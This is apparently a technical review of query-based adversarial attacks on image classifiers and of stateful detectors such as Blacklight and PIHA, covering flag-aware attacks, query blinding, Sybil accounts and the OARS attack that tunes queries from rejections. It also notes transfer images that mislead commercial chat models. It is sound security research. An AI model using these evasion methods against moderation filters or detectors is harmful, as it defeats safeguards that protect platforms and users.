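This method helps some attacks more than others. The Boundary Attack makes no such searches, so the method cannot help it. RayS makes many, and it can often stop a line search without getting any flag, as soon as r has fallen by 10 percent. HopSkipJump uses over 90 percent of its queries for one-bit estimates, and each of these queries has about an even chance of being flagged. Debenedetti and colleagues replaced these estimates with the estimator from OPT, an early label-only attack that measures the distance to the boundary along every random direction. OPT was slow because each direction requires a whole search. With line searches, however, each direction produces at most one flag and reveals a distance instead of a single bit.

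The table shows the median numbers of queries and flags on ResNet-50. The modified attacks use full line searches, and most of their totals are calculated from the ratios in the paper.

| Attack and size of change | Queries | Flags | Queries, modified | Flags, modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack, distance 10 | 4,555 | 3,843 | n/a | n/a |
| OPT, distance 10 | 9,731 | 4,975 | About 1.7 million | 686 |
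| HopSkipJump, distance 10 | 1,752 | 953 | About 1.1 million | About 610 |
| RayS, largest change 8/255 | 328 | 244 | About 390 | 103 |

The modified RayS makes about 60 more queries than the original and avoids about 140 flags, so it is worthwhile if avoiding a flag is worth more than half a query. A version with two-stage searches gets 1.8 times fewer flags than the original and makes 8 percent fewer unflagged queries. The modified HopSkipJump avoids about 340 flags but makes 1.1 million more queries, so it is worthwhile only if avoiding a flag is worth as much as 3,300 queries. Adding two-stage searches to it reduces the extra queries but raises the number of flags above the original attack's.

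### What attackers really pay

Platforms say little about how their filters work, so Debenedetti and colleagues used published rules to estimate how much worse a flagged query is for an attacker than an ordinary one. Meta blocked an account from posting for a day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten, while Facebook users could upload 1,000 photographs to an album. Twitter allowed 2,400 posts a day and suspended accounts after "repeated violations", which they took to mean five to ten. They concluded that one flag is as bad for an attacker as about 1,000 to 10,000 ordinary queries. At that ratio, the modified RayS is clearly worthwhile, but it is unclear whether the modified HopSkipJump is.

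They also tried RayS on a commercial detector of sexual content, using 200 ImageNet pictures that another classifier had marked as sexual. Commercial services accept only whole brightness levels from 0 to 255, which hides the very small changes that many attacks depend on, and the attack needed a visible change of 32/255. The original RayS needed 225 queries and drew 172 flags to reach it, while the modified version needed 311 queries and drew 79 flags. If each account were allowed seven violations, the first attack would use up 25 accounts and the second 12. The detector imposed no penalty, since its customers are supposed to send it such pictures, so the test measures how many flags an attack would get, but not whether it would succeed on a platform that responds to them.

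Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, argue that the modified attacks go too far by ignoring unflagged queries. At 2,400 posts a day, a million unflagged queries would exhaust the daily allowance of about 400 accounts, while 100 flags would close only ten. Their own search counts each flag as c ordinary queries and divides the remaining interval in the ratio 1 to c instead of in half. With c = 9, it tests a point one tenth of the way from the safe end. The query will probably go unflagged, which rules out only a tenth of the interval, but a flag, though it counts nine times as much, rules out nine tenths. When c is 1 this is a binary search, and as c grows it becomes a line search. For c = 1,000, the weighted query total for binary search was about 2.5 times that of their method.

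Salmani and colleagues also found a way to keep HopSkipJump's one-bit estimates. They move the center of the random changes slightly away from the original, so that the classifier flags fewer of them, and give the flagged ones more weight in the sum. Across the prices they tested, their attacks cost less in total than earlier ones, by up to 40 percent in some settings. This helps an attacker, but the gain is much smaller than the hundredfold reductions of earlier years.

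According to the formula, the penalty for a flag can matter more to a defender than a limit on queries. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest judging a defense by how many flags an attacker gets before succeeding. Even the improved attacks are easy to notice by that measure. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), a critique of research on such attacks, notes that a few hundred flagged queries are plenty to alert a defender.

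The line searches also leave different evidence, because they replace a few flagged pictures with long runs of nearly identical pictures that the classifier allows. Debenedetti and colleagues considered only services that count flags, not detectors that compare each query with earlier ones.

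## A detector that watches each account's queries

Black-box attacks send a service long runs of nearly identical pictures. In 2019, Chen, Carlini and Wagner built a detector that checks whether one account has sent too many pictures that look alike, a sign that someone may be building an adversarial example. Earlier detectors examined one image at a time and tried to decide whether it was adversarial. They had a poor record, and Carlini and Wagner had bypassed ten of them in 2017.

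The design assumes that users need an account and that opening one requires something such as a fee, a valid phone number or a credit card. The service returns labels without scores. When the detector flags a query, the service closes the account, and the attacker needs a new one to continue. Chen and colleagues therefore judged their defense by the number of detections before an attack succeeds, which is the number of accounts the attacker loses.

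### How the detector compares pictures

The service keeps a buffer of each account's recent queries, covering either a fixed period or a fixed number of queries. A neural network called the similarity encoder turns every new picture into a list of 256 numbers. The detector measures the Euclidean distance from this list to the list for each query in the account's buffer, then averages the 50 smallest distances. If the average is below a threshold, the detector flags the query.

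Feng and colleagues, who tested the detector later, give the threshold as 1.44. If a customer uploads the same photograph twice, one of the 50 distances is zero. When the other 49 average 3, the mean is 2.94, which is above the threshold, so the detector doesn't flag the account. It does flag an attacker whose last 50 queries all lie within 0.1 of the new one.

An attacker could too easily inflate the distance between raw pixel values, though it would have been simpler to use. Shifting or rotating a picture slightly changes a large share of its pixel values but leaves it looking the same to a person. Adding 0.05 to each of the 3,072 values in a 32-by-32 color picture makes it only a little brighter but moves it a distance of 0.05 × √3,072 = 2.77. Pixel distance would also require the service to store every customer's pictures in full, which takes space and creates a privacy risk.

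Chen and colleagues trained the encoder with a contrastive loss, a formula that scores it on pairs of pictures:

L = ‖e_i − e_p‖² + max(0, m² − ‖e_j − e_n‖²)

Here e_i and e_p are the encodings of a photograph and an altered copy of it. The first term is the squared distance between them, so training pulls them together. The encodings e_j and e_n belong to two different photographs, and the second term penalizes the encoder if they are less than a margin m apart. With m = √10, a pair at a squared distance of 4 adds 10 − 4 = 6 to the loss, while a pair at a squared distance of 12 adds nothing. Without the second term, the encoder could reduce the loss to zero by giving every picture the same encoding.

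The altered copies came from eight kinds of change: two kinds of random noise, shifting, rotating, cropping, scaling the pixel values, and adjusting the brightness or contrast.

To set the threshold, Chen and colleagues supposed that one user sent the whole training set in random order, and chose the value that would flag 0.1 percent of it. Averaging over more neighbors allows a higher threshold at the same false positive rate, which forces an attacker to spread queries farther apart, but it also lets the attacker send more queries before the detector can flag any. The threshold rose steeply up to about 50 neighbors and then leveled off, so they chose 50.

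After the detector flags an account, the service can empty the buffer and close the account, either immediately or after a random number of further queries. The delay makes it harder for the attacker to work out which query triggered the flag.

### Accounts burned per attack

Chen and colleagues tested the detector on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 60,000 color images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes. They ran targeted attacks with ε = 0.05 and let each one continue after every detection, as if the attacker had moved to a new account. The label-only version of NES succeeded every time, with an average of 325,200 queries and 6,377 detections. It needs so many queries because it estimates each missing score by querying 50 random nearby points and counting how many have the target label. The Boundary Attack also succeeded every time, with 14,720 queries and 288 detections.

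Both results amount to one detection for every 51 queries. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) points out that this is the highest rate the detector can reach, because it needs 50 stored queries before it can flag the next one and then starts again with an empty buffer. At that rate, the number of burned accounts is the number of queries divided by 51, so an attack that needs fewer queries burns proportionally fewer accounts.

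### Query blinding

Neither attack was designed to avoid detection, so Chen and colleagues invented query blinding for an adaptive attack, one designed to evade the detector. The attacker wants the classifier's answer for an image x without sending x. They use a blinding function to turn x into a different-looking image, then a revealing function to infer the answer for x from the classifier's answer for the altered image. In the simplest case, the attacker rotates or brightens the image and assumes that the label stays the same. If each query gets a different random change, the queries should no longer look alike to the detector.

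Random changes sometimes produce two similar images, so the attacker can also compare each disguised image with those already sent and generate a new one if it is too similar to any of them.

Besides the eight kinds of change used to train the encoder, Chen and colleagues tried an auto-encoder, a network that redraws an image, which they trained to produce versions that were far apart in pixel distance but kept the same label. They also reduced the number of labels that NES collects for each missing score from 50 to 2, which sharply cut its queries but made it less reliable. The table compares their detector with a version that uses pixel distance, and its averages cover only successful attacks.

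| Attack and disguise | Success rate | Queries | Detections, encoder | Detections, pixel distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, small brightness changes | 55% | 13,500 | 264 | 263 |
| NES, large brightness changes | 43% | 24,500 | 481 | 60 |
| NES, large contrast changes | 37% | 19,100 | 375 | 85 |
| NES, auto-encoder | 76% | 13,400 | 97 | 12 |
| Boundary Attack, brightness | 2% | 24,100 | 473 | n/a |
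| Boundary Attack, auto-encoder | 61% | 34,200 | 240 | n/a |

Small changes moved a picture by 2.32 on average, well under the pixel-distance threshold of about 5.07, so both detectors caught them. Large changes moved it by 5.10. Most of those queries passed the pixel-distance detector, but the encoder-based detector still caught one query in 51.

Blinding failed because it had to hide the similarity between queries from the encoder without changing the classifier's answers, and these demands conflicted. A change that preserves the classifier's answer usually leaves the picture recognizable, and the encoder had learned to ignore such changes. A more drastic change makes the answers less reliable, so the attack needs more queries and gives the detector more chances to catch it. With Gaussian noise, NES never succeeded. For the Boundary Attack, the random changes distorted the answers it uses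 to set its step size, so it shrank its steps and stalled. In later tests, Feng and colleagues also found that blinded attacks tended to evade detection only by moving aimlessly.

The test favored the defense, though, because the encoder had trained on the same eight kinds of change the attacker used, at the same strengths as the attacker's smaller ones. The encoder had not trained on the auto-encoder's changes, and it caught only one of those queries in about 138. The auto-encoder had learned to increase pixel distance, not to fool a similarity encoder, and Chen and colleagues suggested that training it against an imitation of the encoder might make it stronger.

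One form of blinding did work, but it requires scores. The attacker picks a random direction and queries two points far from x, at distances d and d + h, which return scores y₀ and y₁. The score at x is then roughly

y₀ + (d / h) × (y₀ − y₁)

If d is ten times h and the scores are 0.40 and 0.39, the estimate is 0.40 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.50. This works because a network's scores often change almost linearly over short distances. Averaging over several directions makes the estimate more accurate. Chen and colleagues found that this method let the score-based version of NES succeed against their detector, so the defense depends on the service hiding its scores.

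### What a closed account reveals

The encoder is secret, so an attacker can't look up how similar two pictures appear to it, but can learn something about this from when the service closes an account. Sending 51 pictures from a new account and seeing whether the service closes it gives one bit of information about the encoder. Chen and colleagues calculated that the most efficient method is to send 50 pictures, then keep sending pictures that each have about a 1 in 18 chance of setting off the detector, and note which one does, which gives about 5.6 bits per account. They expected an attacker to need thousands of accounts to learn enough about the encoder this way.

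A service can limit the leak by closing accounts only at fixed checkpoints. If it waits until the number of queries reaches the next power of two, and no user sends more than about a million, each closure reveals at most 4.4 bits. But an attacker may then get twice as many queries from each account. With checkpoints 10 percent apart, the attacker gets at most 10 percent more queries from each account, so the auto-encoder attack would need about 88 accounts instead of 97. However, each closure can then reveal up to 6.7 bits.

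Chen and colleagues considered an attacker who has only one account but knows when the next query would be flagged. If the buffer keeps queries for 100 hours, the attacker can wait for it to empty each time. Avoiding 97 detections this way would take 9,700 hours, or more than a year. If the buffer instead holds the last 10,000 queries, the attacker can flush it each time with 10,000 unrelated pictures. At Google's price of $1.50 per thousand queries, this would raise the cost of one adversarial image from about $20 to about $1,500. Storing 100 hours of encodings would cost the defender at most 14 cents a month per user.

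### Cheap accounts and false alarms

An attacker with many accounts doesn't have to wait or flush anything. The detector can't flag an account until it has stored 50 queries from it, so an attacker who moves to a new account after every 50 queries avoids detection. The 97 accounts needed for the auto-encoder attack would cost $970 at $10 each, but less than $10 at ten cents each. Sybil accounts are often cheap, and newer attacks need fewer of them. Feng and colleagues later completed six standard attacks with averages of 2 to 21 accounts. *Blacklight* makes the related criticism that the detector flags less than 2 percent of an attack's queries, so it barely slows an attacker who continues after each ban.

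Other detectors tied to accounts have the same weakness. *FlowGuard* (2026) studies attackers who copy a model by querying it, and tests defenses by spreading one query budget over 100 identities. It proposes judging each query by its content alone, so the number of accounts doesn't matter, but the detector can't use evidence from the query history.

Flagging a query after fewer than 50 neighbors would give an attacker fewer queries before detection, but it would also flag more honest customers. The false positive rate of 0.1 percent is already high for a defense that closes accounts. A customer who sent all 50,000 training pictures would trigger about 50 flags, and the first would close the account. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that a real service might need a lower rate.

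Their rate also comes from a shuffled collection of unrelated photographs, while real customers may send many similar ones. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, warn that stills from a security camera can set off detectors that rely on similarity. When a run of similar pictures arrives, they propose also checking whether the classifier's scores drift. Scores tend to drift during an attack because the attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, but Lee and colleagues expect no such pattern in harmless stills.

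It is also unclear how well the encoder would work on larger pictures. Chen and colleagues chose CIFAR-10 partly because experiments on it need little computation, and four years later Feng and colleagues could still test the detector only on that dataset. The defense covers only attacks on a particular picture. An attacker who will accept any mistake can send unrelated photographs until the classifier gets one wrong. If the classifier is 92 percent accurate, this takes about 13 tries on average.

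### Attacks prepared on another model

A query monitor cannot detect a transfer attack while the attacker prepares it on a surrogate, a model that resembles the target. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) specifies that the attacker sends the target no queries during this preparation, so the service's log contains only the finished image.

A mixed strategy leaves more evidence. Chen and colleagues queried widely spaced points around a picture, trained a surrogate model on the answers and attacked the surrogate. This caused only 82 detections per attempt, the fewest of any attack they tried, but it worked just 14 percent of the time and only when the attacker would accept any wrong label. Failed attempts used as many queries as successful ones, so an attacker would lose nearly 600 accounts per success.

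Chen and colleagues proposed covering attacks made entirely offline by combining their detector with ensemble adversarial training, which trains the classifier on adversarial examples built using several other models. In their test, a simple transfer attack fooled the ordinary classifier on 73.8 percent of pictures and the one trained this way on 14.4 percent. The attack achieved little against the second classifier, which already got 14.6 percent of unaltered pictures wrong. But the training had nearly doubled that error rate, from 7.8 percent.

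Transfer attacks have since become effective against much larger systems. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prepared images on openly available models, without querying the targets, and then tested them on ten commercial chat models that accept pictures. The images misled these commercial models 77.1 percent of the time on average.

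## A detector that compares all users' queries

An attacker who keeps switching accounts can get past a detector that watches each account separately. Huiying Li and colleagues at the University of Chicago assumed that attackers could always get new accounts easily, so they built a detector that ignores which account sent a picture. It compares each new picture with recent pictures from all users and refuses to classify it if it is too similar to any of them. The team published the design in *Blacklight* in 2020 and tested it against more attacks in 2022.

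Putting everyone's queries in one store makes the older detector slow, because it measures the distance from each new query to every stored picture. With a million small pictures stored, each check took 12 seconds, while classification took 0.05 seconds. Comparing pixels was even slower, taking 23 minutes to check one 224-by-224 picture against a million others. Perceptual hashes, which are short codes that barely change when someone crops or recolors a picture, are fast but match too many different pictures. One of them, dhash, wrongly flagged more than 10 percent of a set of Flickr photographs and 67 percent of a set of video frames. Blacklight needed a code unaffected by the tiny changes an attack makes but sensitive to larger ones.

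### From picture to fingerprint

Blacklight first rounds every color value v in the picture, using the formula

rounded value = ⌊((v + s) mod 255) / 50⌋

The brackets mean rounding down, so each range of 50 brightness levels becomes one number. The term s, called a salt, is a secret random number that differs for every position in the picture. It shifts the edges of the ranges, so an attacker can't tell which values are close to an edge.

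Blacklight then lays the rounded values in one row and treats every run of 20 neighboring values (50 for large photographs) as a segment. A 32-by-32 color picture has 3,072 values, so it has 3,053 overlapping segments. A secure hash function turns each segment into a long number that looks random. Identical segments always get the same number, but changing even one value in a segment gives an unrelated number. Blacklight sorts the numbers and keeps the top 50 as the picture's fingerprint. This works like a random sample of the segments, except that the same picture always produces the same sample.

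The store lists each fingerprint under each of its 50 numbers. When a new picture arrives, Blacklight looks up its 50 numbers and counts how many each earlier picture shares. If any earlier picture shares more than 25, the service rejects the query. The lookup time hardly depends on the size of the store. With a million small pictures stored, a check took 4 to 8 milliseconds on a desktop processor, and the fingerprints needed about 2 gigabytes.

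A toy version with invented hash values and no salt shows how the threshold works. Each image has eight gray pixels, each segment has three pixels, and each fingerprint has four numbers. The detector rejects a query that shares more than half of its fingerprint (at least three numbers) with an earlier query.

| Query | Pixels | After rounding | Hashes of the six segments | Fingerprint | Shared with query 1 |
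|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12, 60, 130, 140, 210, 90, 33, 180 | 0 1 2 2 4 1 0 3 | 71, 18, 93, 64, 85, 40 | 93, 85, 71, 64 | n/a |
| 2 | 14, 58, 133, 138, 207, 92, 31, 182 | 0 1 2 2 4 1 0 3 | 71, 18, 93, 64, 85, 40 | 93, 85, 71, 64 | 4 of 4: rejected |
| 3 | 12, 60, 130, 152, 210, 90, 33, 180 | 0 1 2 3 4 1 0 3 | 71, 55, 12, 77, 85, 40 | 85, 77, 71, 55 | 2 of 4: answered |

Query 2 changes every pixel slightly, but rounding removes all the changes. Query 3 changes one pixel by 12 levels, which makes it round to a different value and alters three of the six segments. In a real 32-by-32 picture, each value belongs to at most 20 of the 3,053 segments. About half the segments have to change before the number of matches falls to 25, so an attacker must make at least 76 well-spaced values round differently.

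The noise in an NES attack is far too small to change most of the hashes. It moves nearly every value by less than one brightness level, so at most about one value in a hundred crosses a quantization edge between two queries. A segment of 20 values therefore keeps its hash more than 80 percent of the time.

The 2020 version of *Blacklight* gives an upper limit on the chance that two pictures collide. If D of their N segments differ, the chance is at most

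Σ C(N − D, k) × C(D, 50 − k) / C(N, 50), summed over k from 26 to 50

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. This is the probability that a random draw of 50 segments contains more than 25 unchanged ones. For a 32-by-32 picture, the limit is 99.8 percent if 70 percent of the segments are unchanged, 44 percent if half are, and 0.1 percent if 30 percent are. If only 20 percent are unchanged, it is below one in a million. Measured collision rates were close to the limit.

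### Tests against eight attacks

The researchers ran eight attacks against classifiers for four datasets, with up to 100,000 queries per picture. Two of the attacks have not yet been described in this report: ECO, a score-based attack that does not estimate gradients, and Policy-Driven, a version of HopSkipJump in which a neural network chooses the directions. These are the ImageNet results.

| Attack | Success without Blacklight | Average queries to first detection | Share of queries detected | Success with Blacklight |
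|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, scores | 99% | 2 | 99.4% | 0% |
| NES, labels only | 20% | 2 | 98.2% | 0% |
| ECO | 93% | 2 | 99.6% | 0% |
| Boundary Attack | 74% | 42 | 95.1% | 0% |
| HopSkipJump | 99% | 7 | 98.7% | 0% |
| QEBA | 100% | 6 | 98.3% | 0% |
| SurFree | 100% | 7 | 97.6% | 0% |
| Policy-Driven | 100% | 8 | 99.1% | 0% |

No attack succeeded on the other three datasets either. Blacklight took longest to detect the Boundary Attack, which approaches the original picture slowly. On the smaller pictures, Blacklight caught only about 64 percent of that attack's queries, but that was enough to stop the attack, even when the researchers allowed a million queries.

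These tests favored the defense in one respect, the number of queries the attacks needed. Each run aimed for a randomly chosen wrong label, which takes many queries, and the eight attacks did not include Square Attack, which needs very few when any wrong label will do. Feng and colleagues later found that Blacklight stopped the ordinary Square Attack, but when they randomly rotated, shifted and zoomed each query, the attack succeeded on 14 to 33 percent of pictures, depending on the dataset. The successful runs took two queries on average, so a similarity detector had almost nothing to compare.

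The Blacklight paper simulates faster attacks by keeping only an evenly spaced sample of each attack's queries. With 50 queries kept per attack, Blacklight still detected every run of four attacks and 89 percent of Boundary Attack runs. With ten kept, it detected at least 91 percent of runs for three attacks, but only 48 percent for the Boundary Attack and 31 percent for label-only NES.

A text version of Blacklight replaces each word in a film review with a list of numbers that represents the word's meaning, then rounds and hashes the numbers as before. It detected three attacks on a text classifier at the second query and stopped them all, with a false positive rate of 0.49 percent. Like the image attacks, these attacks make small changes to one original, but attackers of chat services don't have to do that.

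### Harmless pictures that collide

A store of queries shared by all users gives each harmless picture many more chances to match something. With a threshold of 25, the false positive rate was below 0.1 percent on the four test datasets. The rate was 0.37 percent when the researchers sent a million ImageNet photographs without clearing the store. For Flickr photographs found with a single keyword, it also averaged 0.37 percent, ranging from 0.03 percent for "fly" to 1.01 percent for "snail". For about 554,000 video frames of celebrities, it was 1.74 percent.

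The researchers removed exact duplicates before the Flickr and video tests. A duplicate always collides, because all 50 numbers match. On average, 1,036 of the 80,000 pictures for each Flickr keyword were duplicates, so including them would raise the rate from 0.37 percent to about 1.7 percent. Users of a real service may send the same popular picture thousands of times. The service could return its earlier answer to exact copies, so an attacker would learn nothing new from them, but the service would have to store its answers too.

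False alarms also increase with traffic. Facebook's moderation system was handling about 300 million images a day in 2012. At a false positive rate of 0.37 percent, such a service would reject 1.1 million harmless pictures a day, and the true rate would probably be higher because the store would hold far more than a million fingerprints. The check for drifting scores that Lee and colleagues proposed is meant to remove these false alarms. In their tests, it kept the false positive rate to 6 percent or less, compared with 42 percent for an existing stateful detector.

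### Rejecting queries instead of closing accounts

If a service closes an attacker's account, the attacker can open another, and closing an account by mistake locks out an honest customer. Rejecting individual queries works however many accounts the attacker has, and a customer whose query is rejected by mistake loses only one answer. But rejection stops an attack only if the detector catches nearly every attack query, and the older detector caught less than 2 percent.

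The Blacklight paper suggests clearing stored fingerprints about once a day, since a service can't keep them forever. A patient attacker could stop after each rejection and continue after the next reset. In the paper's tests on CIFAR-10, the fastest attack, HopSkipJump, needed an average of 1,092 resets to succeed, or about three years. Label-only NES needed 65,837, or about 180 years.

The three-year figure is roughly the number of queries in the attack, converted to days at one answer per day, so an attack that needs 200 queries would take less than seven months. The wait also applies to each picture rather than to each attacker. Because unrelated pictures rarely collide, someone could work on a thousand at once and finish them all in about the same three years.

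Each rejection also shows the attacker that the detector counts two pictures as similar, and unlike a ban, it leaves the attacker's account open. An attacker can send a picture followed by a slightly altered copy, then repeat this with larger or smaller changes to find the smallest change that passes. The designers used such pairs to work out the rounding step and the segment length, then changed at least one value in every segment by enough to alter its hash. This attack succeeded in up to 25 percent of runs without the salt and in none with it. Even when the designers gave the attacker every setting except the salts, which let the queries get past the detector, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries, because the changes that hid the queries also made the answers useless for the search.

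That result applies only to the ways of hiding queries that the designers tried. Lee and colleagues later got a modified Boundary Attack past Blacklight without sending many test queries. They exploited the difference between the similarity a detector is supposed to measure and its quick estimate from a few segments.

A service could hide its rejections by returning random labels, but Feng and colleagues point out two problems. An attacker might recognize the random answers from their distribution, and anyone who sent the same picture twice could get a wrong label for an unaltered image, which is the mistake the defense is meant to prevent.

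*Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) describes a privacy risk that a shared store also creates. If a service rejects a picture the first time someone sends it, another user has probably sent the same picture, or a nearly identical one, since the last reset. A person who has a copy of a private photograph can use this to check whether anyone else has submitted it. A separate store for each account would remove this risk, but it would again let attackers evade detection by using many accounts.

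### PIHA and a different fingerprint

*PIHA* (Choi, Shin and Choi, 2023) kept the shared store and the rejections but changed the fingerprint. It first blurs the picture slightly and keeps only its hue, discarding how vivid and bright the colors are. It then adds up the values in blocks of 7 by 7 pixels and records whether each block's total is higher or lower than those of its neighbors. Random noise mostly cancels out over 49 pixels, so it rarely changes which of two blocks has the higher total.

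At the default settings, PIHA stopped fewer ordinary attacks than Blacklight. Feng and colleagues found that on ImageNet, NES succeeded against PIHA on 14 percent of pictures and Square Attack on 28 percent, while neither succeeded on any picture against Blacklight. Such results depend on the detector's threshold as well as its fingerprint.

### How much a detector can catch

In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) derived an upper limit on the detection rate for a given false positive rate. The limit depends on the feature extractor, the part of a detector that turns a picture into a fingerprint or encoding.

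They assume that the attacker adds Gaussian noise of typical size β to each of a picture's d values, as NES does. The detector flags two pictures if their features are within a distance τ of each other. The feature extractor scales the distance between two pictures by a factor between K_L and K_U. The average distance between two harmless pictures is M, and the false positive rate α is the chance that the detector flags two harmless pictures.

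The proof has two steps. Noise of length r moves the features by at least K_L × r, so the detector can catch only noise no longer than τ / K_L. The defender would therefore like a large τ, but any two harmless pictures within τ / K_U of each other will collide. Because harmless pictures are M apart on average, a false positive rate of α is possible only if τ is at most K_U × M / (1 − α). Combining the two steps gives

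detection rate ≤ P(length of noise ≤ (K_U / K_L) × M / (1 − α))

Suppose a picture has 3,072 values, M is 10, α is 1 percent and K_U / K_L is 1. The detector can then catch only noise shorter than 10 / 0.99 = 10.1. The length of the noise is close to β√d. For β = 0.05, that is 2.8, so a detection rate of 100 percent is possible. For β = 0.2, it is about 11.1, and the highest possible detection rate is almost zero. If K_U / K_L is 2, the limit on length doubles to 20.2, and a rate of 100 percent is possible again. A high ratio helps because the extractor can shrink attack noise while stretching the differences between unrelated pictures, whereas at a ratio of 1 it only rescales pixel distance.

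We can learn little from the formula about detectors in practice. It limits detection only when the noise is about as large as the difference between two unrelated pictures. The false positive rate, α, also has almost no effect, since raising it from 0.1 to 1 percent raises the limit on length by just 0.9 percent. Blacklight and PIHA don't meet the assumption about stretching either, because their features can jump when a value crosses an edge.

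The experiments are better evidence of a trade-off. Hooda and colleagues varied the thresholds of both detectors. They measured false positives on up to a million pictures from each of two datasets, and detection on 100 pictures with added noise. In every case, catching more attack queries meant flagging more harmless pictures. More noise made the trade-off worse, and on ImageNet both detectors did poorly once β rose above 0.01. In Feng and colleagues' later-stage tests of Blacklight, a looser threshold raised the false positive rate from 0.2 to 0.9 percent.

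To test the role of the feature extractor, Hooda and colleagues measured how far noise of β = 0.01 moved the features of 10,000 ImageNet pictures. These distances varied more for PIHA than for the other detector, which suggests a higher K_U / K_L, and PIHA detected more at the same false positive rate. This agrees with the formula, but it compares only two detectors.

An attacker who adds enough noise to avoid detection also makes less progress with each step, because the farther a noisy copy is from the picture, the less its score helps in estimating the slope there. When Hooda and colleagues followed gradients estimated with different amounts of noise, larger β moved the classifier less toward a mistake. They also state a theorem about this, but its proof covers only estimates that are too large, so the measurements are more convincing.

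The attack may still succeed despite slower progress, since some intermediate amount of noise may avoid most collisions and still give a useful gradient. An attacker can search for that amount by watching which queries the service rejects. The same six researchers had already broken both detectors this way in Feng et al.

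## The adaptive attack that broke four image detectors

In 2023, Feng and colleagues used a detector's rejections to work out how far apart an attack's queries had to be to avoid rejection, then spaced them just that far apart. They broke all four detectors they tested, including Blacklight, which had stopped every ordinary attack they tried.

The method is called OARS, short for oracle-guided adaptive rejection sampling. Rejection sampling draws random candidates and discards those that fail a test. OARS uses the service's own detector as the test. The detector stays on throughout, and the attacker doesn't need to know which detector the service uses, or whether it has one.

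### How rejections tune the search

Query attacks on images have up to three parts: estimating a gradient, taking a step and locating the decision boundary. Normally, all three involve sending images that are very close together. OARS keeps these parts but uses the detector's rejections to choose how far apart the images should be.

For gradient estimation, the distance depends on σ, the size of the random noise. The ordinary NES attack uses a σ so small that nearly all the noisy copies collide. On ImageNet, OARS uses binary search to look for a better value between 0.01 and 0.5. It first sends 20 copies with noise at the midpoint, 0.255. If the detector rejects more than one of the 20, the noise is too small and the search moves to the upper half of the range. Otherwise, it moves to the lower half.

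Suppose the detector rejects none of the 20 copies at 0.255 or at the next midpoint, 0.13, but rejects six at 0.07. The smallest noise that passes then lies between 0.07 and 0.13. Ten rounds take 200 queries and narrow the range to about 0.0005. The attack searches for the smallest noise that passes because larger noise gives a poorer estimate of the slope.

OARS then estimates the gradient with noise of that size. If the detector rejects a noisy copy, the attack draws another from the same distribution, up to a limit. It then averages the answers it has received, even if some are missing.

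Query blinding distorted the classifier's answers, but OARS uses the same noise to keep its queries apart and to measure the slope, so the answers remain useful. When Feng and colleagues added random rotations, shifts and zooms to a version of their attack that only replaced rejected queries, the success rate fell in many cases.

The extra noise can be very small. Park, McLaughlin and Alouani (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, ran the NES version of OARS against Blacklight on CIFAR-10 and set the amount of noise by hand. Raising the noise setting from 0.005 to 0.01 cut the share of queries Blacklight detected from 95.8 percent to 3.9 percent, and raised the share of pictures on which the attack succeeded from 1.5 percent to 94.5 percent. The change is abrupt because Blacklight has a sharp threshold.

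OARS runs the same kind of binary search to find the smallest step that the detector accepts. If the detector still rejects a step, OARS tries another direction.

The binary search for the boundary causes collisions because each step halves the distance between queries. If the two starting images are 50 apart, the second query is 12.5 from the first, the third is 6.25 from the second, and the fifth is only 1.6 from the fourth. HopSkipJump normally continues far beyond this point, but OARS uses rejections to determine when to stop. If the detector rejects the fifth query, the attack uses the fourth, which locates the boundary less exactly.

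Square Attack only takes steps, and it normally changes one square per query. The OARS version changes several squares at once and uses rejections to find the smallest number of squares that gets past the detector.

### Results against the four detectors

Feng and colleagues adapted NES, Square Attack, HopSkipJump, QEBA, SurFree and the Boundary Attack. They tested Blacklight and PIHA on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a celebrity-face dataset with 307 identities, and tested Chen, Carlini and Wagner's per-account detector only on CIFAR-10. Each test used 100 inputs, allowed up to 100,000 queries per input and, for images, limited the size of the change to 0.05. NES, HopSkipJump and QEBA had to produce a particular wrong label, while any wrong label counted as a success for the other attacks.

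The fourth detector, IIoT-SDA, protects a classifier that detects malware on internet-connected industrial devices. It arranges a program's bytes in a grid, encodes the grid with a neural network and compares the encoding with those of the 11 nearest earlier queries from the same account. It rejects the query if the encodings are too close. *IIoT Deep Malware Threat Hunting*, which introduced the detector in 2022, gives a detection rate of 93.1 percent.

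The table shows how often the attacks succeeded against Blacklight, with the average number of queries per successful attack in brackets. In the "retries only" columns, the attack replaces rejected queries but doesn't tune its distances.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, retries only | CIFAR-10, full OARS | ImageNet, retries only | ImageNet, full OARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 0% | 99% (1,540) | 0% | 100% (10,551) |
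| Square Attack | 0% | 93% (218) | 0% | 84% (173) |
| HopSkipJump | 0% | 82% (1,615) | 0% | 50% (27,620) |
| QEBA | 0% | 98% (1,294) | 0% | 50% (37,924) |
| SurFree | 79% (48) | 81% (145) | 71% (204) | 93% (1,006) |
| Boundary Attack | 7% (682) | 98% (3,302) | 28% (1,024) | 38% (4,262) |

The ordinary versions of all six attacks had a 0 percent success rate, but Feng and colleagues ended those runs at the first collision. SurFree needed little change beyond being allowed to continue after a collision, since it can replace a rejected direction with another random one. Retrying did not help NES, HopSkipJump or QEBA, because a new copy with equally small noise also collides. On a larger sample of 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, the full adaptive versions succeeded on 83 to 99 percent.

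PIHA did no better. Square Attack succeeded against it on 99 percent of CIFAR-10 images with an average of 191 queries, and SurFree succeeded on every ImageNet image with an average of 1,892. On the malware task, the ordinary SurFree attack already succeeded 91 percent of the time, and the OARS versions of Square Attack, HopSkipJump and QEBA reached 100 percent.

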